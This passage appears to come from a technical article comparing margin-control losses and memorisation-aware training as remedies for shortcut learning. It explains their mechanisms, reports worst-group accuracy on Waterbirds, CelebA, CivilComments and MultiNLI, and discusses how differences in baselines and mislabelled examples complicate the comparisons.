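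By the theorem mentioned earlier, a linear model with fewer inputs than training examples uses only the core feature if all its margins are equal. The proof is short. Let the common margin be b. A model with weight b on the core feature and zero elsewhere gives every example the margin b. The difference between its weights and those of any other model with the same margins contributes zero to every margin. This gives n equations, one per training example, in d unknowns, one per input. If n exceeds d, the noise is random, and the training set contains both ordinary examples and exceptions, the only solution is zero, so the two models are the same.

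When d exceeds n, the guarantee no longer holds, because a model can use the noise inputs to equalise the margins. Suppose there are 5,000 examples, 20 of them exceptions, a shortcut of size 10 and 10,000 noise inputs. A model can give every example a margin of exactly 1 without using the core feature, and the squared length of its weights is only about 0.03, compared with 1 for a model that uses the core feature alone. So if training finds the equal-margin solution with the smallest squared length, that solution will still rely on the shortcut and the noise. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that the equal-margin solution is no longer unique in this case, and their evidence that their losses help large networks comes from experiments.

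Those experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the range over the four losses. "Group labels" means that the researchers used group labels on the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

| Dataset | Ordinary, group labels | Margin control, group labels | Ordinary, no group labels | Margin control, no group labels |
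|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Every loss beat ordinary training in every column, although each figure averages only two runs. None took longer per epoch. On CelebA, careful tuning of the learning rate and weight decay alone changed ordinary training's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points, so comparing with a poorly tuned baseline would exaggerate the benefit.

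### Memorisation-aware training

The method of Bayat and colleagues uses the fact that a network which has memorised an exception gets it wrong when the exception is left out of training. They first train two networks on random halves of the data, and let each one predict the labels of the half it didn't see. These held-out predictions then modify the loss of a new network:

loss = −log of the probability that softmax(f(x) + log p_ho(·|x)) gives to the correct label.

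Here f(x) is the list of the new network's scores, or logits, one for each class. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and p_ho contains the corrected held-out probabilities. If the held-out networks confidently call a picture a cow, but only 90% of the pictures they call cows are cows, the correction replaces their confidence with 0.9. The method has one extra setting, a temperature that makes the held-out predictions sharper or softer.

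Suppose the held-out networks predict from the background alone, which is right for 90% of the pictures. The correct label then has a held-out probability of 0.9 for an ordinary picture and 0.1 for an exception, which shifts their margins by +2.2 and −2.2. When the new network's scores are still zero, an ordinary picture pushes on the weights with strength 0.1 and an exception with strength 0.9. Weighted by their share of the data, the ordinary pictures push the background weight up by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the exceptions push it down by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. These pushes cancel, while all the pictures push the core weight up, so the shortcut no longer has a head start.

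Shifting the margins by a fixed amount was enough for the model to classify new exceptions correctly in Bayat and colleagues' simulation with noise features. On Waterbirds, estimated memorisation scores were lower than after ordinary training, and about the same for exceptions as for ordinary pictures. But a fixed shift has the same weakness as extra weight on exceptions. Once the margins are large, a shift of 2.2 makes little difference, and a linear model that trains for long enough should still approach the max-margin solution. Part of the method's success is probably due to stopping training when worst-group validation accuracy no longer improves.

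The table shows the results in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, with average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second. The task in MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions, which gives models a shortcut.

| Dataset | Group labels for validation | Ordinary training | Memorisation-aware training |
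|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | yes | 97.3% / 72.6% | 90.4% / 88.1% |
| CelebA | yes | 95.6% / 47.2% | 92.4% / 90.5% |
| MultiNLI | yes | 82.4% / 67.9% | 79.4% / 74.6% |
| CivilComments | yes | 83.1% / 69.5% | 84.3% / 74.0% |
| Waterbirds | no | 83.5% / 66.4% | 90.4% / 88.1% |
| CelebA | no | 95.4% / 54.3% | 92.3% / 89.9% |
| MultiNLI | no | 82.1% / 67.9% | 79.6% / 73.0% |
| CivilComments | no | 81.3% / 67.2% | 85.7% / 68.1% |

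The gain in worst-group accuracy is very large on CelebA and modest on the two text datasets. Without group labels, the gain almost disappears on CivilComments. With group labels, the method lowered average accuracy by about seven points on Waterbirds and three on CelebA and MultiNLI. Whether the gain justifies this loss depends on how common exceptions will be when people use the model.

### What the comparisons leave out

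These gains can't be compared directly with those from margin control, because the baselines differ too much. With group labels for validation, ordinary training on CelebA has a worst-group accuracy of 72.8% in one paper and 47.2% in the other. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to the examples a first network gets wrong, scores 71.7% on Waterbirds in the experiments of Puli and colleagues, but Bayat and colleagues quote its original result as 86.7%. Differences in tuning can evidently change accuracy by as much as the effects the papers report.

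All four datasets have shortcuts that researchers already knew about, including one they deliberately added to Waterbirds. Someone with a new dataset may not know the groups, and so can't measure worst-group accuracy. Without group labels, memorisation-aware training treats the validation examples that the held-out networks get wrong as exceptions to the shortcut. This works only if those networks rely on the shortcut and make few mistakes for other reasons.

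Wrong labels are a particular problem for this approach. The predictions of held-out networks will usually differ from a wrong label, just as they differ from the label of a cow on sand, so the modified loss puts more emphasis on both examples. This is the intended effect for the cow, but it also increases the pressure to fit the wrong label. A network that can interpolate will probably fit that label by memorising the noise in the mislabelled picture.
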